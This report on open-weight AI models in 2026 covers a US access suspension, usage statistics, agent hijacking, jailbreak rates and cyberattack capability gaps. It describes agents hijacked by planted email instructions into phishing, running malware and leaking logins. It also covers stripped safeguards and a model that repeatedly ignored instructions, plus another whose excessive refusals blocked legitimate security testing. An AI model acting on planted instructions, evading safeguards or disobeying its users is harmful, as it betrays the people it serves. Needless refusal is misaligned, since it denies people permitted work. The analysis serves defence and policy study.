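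On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the country. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but it considered the bypass minor. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

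Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers lost the best agent for 19 days but still had good ones. Even so, the episode was a strong argument for open weights. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence on 16 June, four days after the order, and nobody can switch off the copies that people have downloaded since. Removing the original page would do little to limit access either. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes Hugging Face accounts that repackage and re-upload models from both Chinese and Western developers.

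This permanence fully protects only those who can run the weights themselves. A host can drop a model, and a government can tell hosts to do so. The ban on Chinese open-weight models that American officials reportedly considered would probably have immediately cut off most Americans who rent access to these models. A company with its own copy and chips could keep running the model, though it might be breaking the law.

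Licences also affect hosts more than people who download a model. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from larger hosts of Kimi K3. Since few people can run the model themselves, this gives Moonshot some control over who can rent it and on what terms. The licences for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have no such condition.

### How much people use open models

K2 Thinking had few downloads at first, despite its high scores. CAISI found that in the model's first month, it had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek-R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss had in their first months.

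*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) divides a model's downloads by those of the tenth-most-downloaded model in its size class at the same age. K2 Thinking scored about 1, meaning it roughly matched that model. Its successor, Kimi K2.5, rose from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after 90 days, and GLM-5 reached 20 within a month. Interest in the largest open models rose sharply in early 2026, as they improved at agent tasks.

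Downloads are a poor guide to who uses agents. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads, partly because automated software tests fetch them repeatedly. A host, meanwhile, can download a large model once and serve thousands of customers. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored below 1 on Lambert and Brand's measure even though DeepSeek's models were among the most popular on OpenRouter.

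Hosts' traffic is more informative, although it leaves out everyone who runs a model privately. The table combines figures from OpenRouter and Menlo's survey with data from Vercel, whose gateway passes requests from applications to models. The Vercel figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* and, for August, from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

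| Where and when | Open-weight share of tokens (%) | Open-weight share of spending (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, first week of December 2025 | 31 | – |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11 | Under 4 |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29 | Under 4 |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36 | Nearly 9 |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56 | – |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78 | Just over 25 |
| American companies in Menlo's survey, September 2026 | – | 4 |

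Open models now process most of the tokens on both platforms, but most of the money still goes to closed models. On OpenRouter in November, closed models cost about ten times as much per token on average as open models. Token counts also overstate how much work open models do, because agents reread the same text repeatedly. Agents made only 21% of OpenRouter's requests that month but used 79% of the tokens.

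Menlo's 4% is probably the better guide to large American companies, many of which buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, while OpenRouter attracts developers who want to compare models and prices. Spending records from the payments company Ramp also suggest modest adoption. In July 2026, 6.1% of Ramp customers that paid for AI used platforms that provide open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

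Researchers rely on open models more than businesses do. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that open-weight families made up 59.3% of model uses in language-model papers that covered several families. Such papers often test many models just to compare them, so including an open model doesn't mean the researchers preferred it.

### Did the 2025 models fall short in practice?

Lambert judged GLM-5.2 to be the first open model that felt right as a general agent, which implies that the open models of 2025 were not good enough for everyday agent work despite their scores. Cloutier and colleagues write of early 2025 that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work," whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

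*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) examined OpenRouter's traffic up to November 2025. Open models had reached about a third of all tokens, but more than half of their use was roleplay, such as interactive stories and games, and only 15–20% was programming. For most of the period, Claude accounted for more than 60% of customers' spending on programming. Developers who gave models tools mainly chose closed ones such as Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash.

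Programming and technology made up 39% of the use of Chinese open models, more than roleplay, and some tool-using work had begun to move to GLM-4.5. The study ended just after K2 Thinking came out, too early to show whether developers would adopt it. Open models were already useful for coding help in 2025, but there is little sign that many people trusted them with long tasks.

It is less clear whether GLM-5.2 was the first to cross the threshold. Lambert admits he had not tried Kimi K2.7 or GLM-5.1, its closest rivals, so he can't rule out that one of them would have felt right too. Coinbase chose K2.7 alongside GLM-5.2, and Lindy chose DeepSeek V4, which came out in April.

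Lambert had also predicted an "explosion in usage" once an open model matched Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Usage did surge, but GLM-5.2 was not the main cause. Open models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway nearly tripled between April and June, but GLM-5.2's weights were public for only the last two weeks of that period. DeepSeek's share rose from under 1% to 22.6%, while the combined share of all other open models fell from at least 10% to about 6%. In July, the most-used model was DeepSeek's cheap V4 Flash. DeepSeek also gained most of the share that Google lost in personal assistants, a different kind of work from what Lambert was testing.

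Several open models seem to have become good enough for ordinary agent work in the spring of 2026, and low prices then determined which ones people used most. If so, the best open models of 2025 were within months of closed models on tests, but most users didn't rely on open models as agents until 2026, and most of those users rented the models or used them through a product.

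## Safeguards, hijacking and misuse of open-weight agents

As companies began to rely on open-weight agents in 2026, they risked outsiders turning those agents against them. This risk depends mostly on how well the model resists manipulation. Criminals or hostile states could also use equally capable agents to attack other people, a danger that depends on what the model can do and whether anyone can stop its misuse.

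### Agents that follow planted instructions

Agent hijacking works because a model receives a stranger's email in the same stream of text as its user's request, so it may follow instructions in the email as if they came from the user. The attacker doesn't need a password because the agent already has access to the user's mailbox and files.

In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 followed malicious instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents running on American frontier models. NIST reports that, in a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over users' login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI evaluated. DeepSeek-V3.1, released three months later, was less secure but scored ten points higher on CAISI's run of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

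The ratio doesn't show how often the agents failed. If it compares average failure rates, the American models failed at most about 8% of the time, because a rate 12 times higher can't exceed 100%. If the rates were 1% and 12%, and each agent read 20 hostile messages that counted as independent attempts, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 18% for the first agent and 92% for the second. Copies of the same message would tend to succeed or fail together, so the real difference could be smaller.

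CAISI compared DeepSeek with American developers, and one of the four American models it evaluated, gpt-oss, also has open weights. The result is therefore better evidence about DeepSeek's training in 2025 than about open-weight models in general.

GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did much better the following year. In July 2026 CAISI tested it in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI collected 31 publicly known attacks and used whichever worked best against each model, with four goals for the attacker. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models.

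CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models, and the tailored attacks covered a single attacker goal. The closed models ran with all their developers' protective software, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its published weights. This comparison is realistic for a company that installs GLM-5.2 without adding filters, but it may overstate the difference between the models themselves.

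In a public contest described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once. Some failed far more often than others, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. A company with a less robust model therefore has to worry about attacks developed against other companies' agents.

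The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that attacks of this kind were becoming less successful, but that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. Developers respond by adding protection at several stages, including training, deployment and later monitoring. A company that runs an open model on its own computers gets only the training-stage protection from the developer and has to supply the rest.

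An agent can also cause trouble without an attacker. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Lambert and others had by then judged open models good enough for everyday agent work, so companies were probably giving them more access just as these weaknesses were being discovered. For deployers, a narrow gap adds to the danger mainly because they trust a skilled model with more than its resistance to manipulation justifies.

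### What a developer gives up with the weights

The developer of a closed model can police its use because every request passes through servers that the developer or a licensed host controls. Z.ai and Moonshot can do the same on their own services, but not for copies of their models that others run elsewhere.

| Measure | Closed model | Open-weight model at a hosting company | Open-weight model on the user's own computers |
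|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for misuse | The developer can do it | The host can do it | Nobody outside can do it |
| Closing an account | The developer can do it | The host can, but the customer can go to another | There is no account |
| Repairing a safeguard | Takes effect for everyone | Takes effect when the host installs it | Takes effect only if the user wants it |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer can do it | Each host has to decide | Impossible |

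The largest open models need expensive hardware, so most people rent them from hosts, which could police some misuse. But hosts can't police users who can afford to run the models themselves, and those users matter most for misuse. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.

Those safeguards were often weak to begin with. In the 2025 evaluation, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 did better in 2026, refusing most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious questions about cyberattacks, with or without a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) without stating a malicious purpose.

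The wording of the requests may also explain a worse result in SaferAI's tests, where GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test, according to The Next Web. Refusals on that scale would also hinder legitimate security work, as Hugging Face discovered during its emergency.

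Anthropic tested the next version, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed the tests, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but they point in the same direction as CAISI's and SaferAI's findings on GLM-5.2.

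Closed models' safeguards are not secure either. AISI's testers found weaknesses in every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They also found that, of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. Good safeguards make misuse slower and harder, and give the developer more time to notice it.

A developer of open weights has to do all its safety work before release. Besides delaying publication, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, it can try to make the model less capable of harm. Moonshot says it did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by cutting hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Restoring a missing skill is harder for a user than removing a trained refusal. But a model that is good at programming may still be good at attacking programs,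 and K3.1 Pro did well in later cyber tests.

### How far behind open models are at cyberattacks

Cyber misuse has been measured better than any other kind. AISI's July 2026 estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months comes from two types of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, from what a technically trained novice could do to what would take someone with ten years' experience in security. Each model gets five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models released four months earlier, at all four levels.

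In the second type of test, the agent must carry out a long attack on a simulated network. One such network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown lags of six to ten months.

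AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls halfway through lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long plan. The upper figure of seven months applies only to GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro must have lagged the best closed models by more than seven months on The Last Ones, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for cyber work.

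AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average over ten runs, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so K3 can complete the attack, but ten runs are too few to tell how reliably.

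K3 was much weaker at developing exploits. The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The most capable models gained full control of the target program on 20 of them on average, and K3 on none.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes several limits to these results. The simulated network contains a deliberate attack route, and the agent starts with access to the network. No one is defending the network, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The two institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone has given it access. The test provides no evidence that it could defeat a well-defended network.

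The testers had also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. A criminal who subscribes to one of those models gets it with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The gap between 17 steps and 28.5 therefore measures the difference in skill, and the difference in what an attacker could use may be smaller or even favour K3.

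Open models have improved since then. Epoch AI combines cyber tests into a single score, as it does for general ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October 2026, between GPT-5.4 from March at 157 and GPT-5.5 from April at 162. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Epoch AI counts back from October to the two GPT releases, which gives the six to seven months in the title of Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. But GLM-5.3's weights had already been out for some weeks by October. Counting from their planned release at the end of August gives roughly four to six months, which is close to AISI's range. Mantell and Stewart add that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

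Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security. K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, performed about as well as a closed model from June, so the lag was still around five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI had warned in July that open models might not repeat the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring, but they seem to have repeated it without falling further behind.

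### How much danger open release adds

A capable open model adds to the danger only to the extent that it lets people do harm they couldn't have done with closed models, older open models or ordinary hacking tools. Of 100 hypothetical criminal groups that want to break into company networks, perhaps 40 already have the skill, another 20 can trick a closed model into helping, and 15 of the rest can't afford to run a large open model or don't know how. Publishing the weights gives the remaining 25 a new ability. It may also help the first 60 work faster, more cheaply or without being watched.

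Nobody has reliable figures for these groups, so the argument relies on indirect evidence. Misuse of closed models is well documented. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model Claude in the first large espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites the campaign as a turning point. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also ran on closed models, and they were under OpenAI's control at the time. But Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because it could see activity on its customers' accounts. It could not have seen that activity if the attackers had run an open model on their own machines.

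The security researcher Joshua Saxe makes the broadest case that the added risk is small in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation with traditional methods, so AI gives it little new. In his view, defenders have more reason to adopt AI quickly because they are losing. They also outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and can check their software before release. Saxe notes that AI has been able to write convincing scam messages for years without transforming crime.

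Saxe also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor them and block abuse. That is a good reason to give defenders wide access to closed models, but it weakens the claim that open release adds little. If monitoring drives attackers away from closed models, a comparable model without monitoring would be very useful to them. Saxe accepts that stronger American open models would help some attackers, but he thinks it is more dangerous for Western companies to let models under Chinese influence run commands on their servers.

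AISI estimates that, at the developers' own rates, a full-length run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A cheap model that usually fails could still add to the number of successful attacks if an attacker uses it against many poorly protected targets. On a real network, though, failed attempts can alert the defenders.

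Lambert argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had been an open-weight model in April. He thought cyberattacks would have increased, but that existing trends would have sped up rather than the level of risk changing suddenly. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered to be in the same class. More than a month after its weights came out, he saw little public sign of new harm.

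A wave of newly disclosed critical flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for a period that will force the software industry into expensive changes. He notes that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. The wave is also hard to interpret because disclosures rise when defenders use AI to find and report flaws. A better measure would be the number of successful attacks in which investigators could show that the attacker used an open model, but an attacker's private copy leaves few records.

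If each release is judged by the risk it adds, every release could pass while the total risk keeps growing. Once GLM-5.3 was public, a second open model at the same level added little risk, and the next one will be only slightly better than the last. Judging added risk is most useful for the first open model to reach a new level of skill, which is also when the length of the lag behind closed models matters.

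### A period for defenders to prepare

Open-weight models lag the best closed models by about five months, which gives defenders who can use the closed models that long to prepare. Anthropic planned for this when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. According to Fasano and colleagues, those organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. By late September, Anthropic considered that head start over because GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities of the same kind.

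Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described the present as a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protection before advanced attack skills become widely available. The two companies probably mean different levels of skill. The window that began with Mythos Preview had ended, but the best closed models were by then 11 points ahead of GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber scale, so a new window had already begun. Both companies sell closed models and gain if governments accept that the best models should reach defenders first.

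After a flaw is found, someone has to write and test a fix, the software's maker has to release it, and users have to install it. In an October 2026 report, researchers at Epoch AI examined the delay between writing a fix and releasing it. The makers of the Firefox browser publish fixes in its source code before users receive them in an update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore reveal the flaw to attackers and put users at risk until they install the update. Software makers need to release fixes sooner after writing them, and users need to install updates sooner.

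The value of the lag depends on how quickly an industry repairs its flaws. The table assumes, for illustration, that repairing half of the remaining flaws always takes the same time. It shows how many would be left when an open model catches up after 8 months (the middle of AISI's range for most of 2025) or 5.5 months (the middle of its range for mid-2026).

| Time to repair half of the flaws | Left after 8 months (%) | Left after 5.5 months (%) |
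|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 16 | 28 |
| 12 months | 63 | 73 |

The narrower gap makes the outcome worse in every row, but the speed of repair matters much more. A hospital that needs a year to replace half of its vulnerable software would still have been exposed to most of the flaws under the longer lag of 2025. Cutting that time to three months would help it far more than restoring the 2025 lag.

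Much of what organisations need to do is ordinary security work. Saxe's list includes closing administration pages that anyone on the internet can reach, requiring a second proof of identity at login, replacing software with known flaws, limiting what each account can do, and dividing networks so that one break-in doesn't expose everything. The simulated network that Kimi K3 completed once in ten runs had no active defenders, so an organisation that monitors its systems and responds to alarms would be a harder target.

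Some defenders also get less time to prepare than others. Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, and everyone else had to wait for those organisations to make repairs or use closed models whose safeguards may block security research. Many smaller defenders first got a model of that kind without such restrictions when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which attackers could use from the same day.
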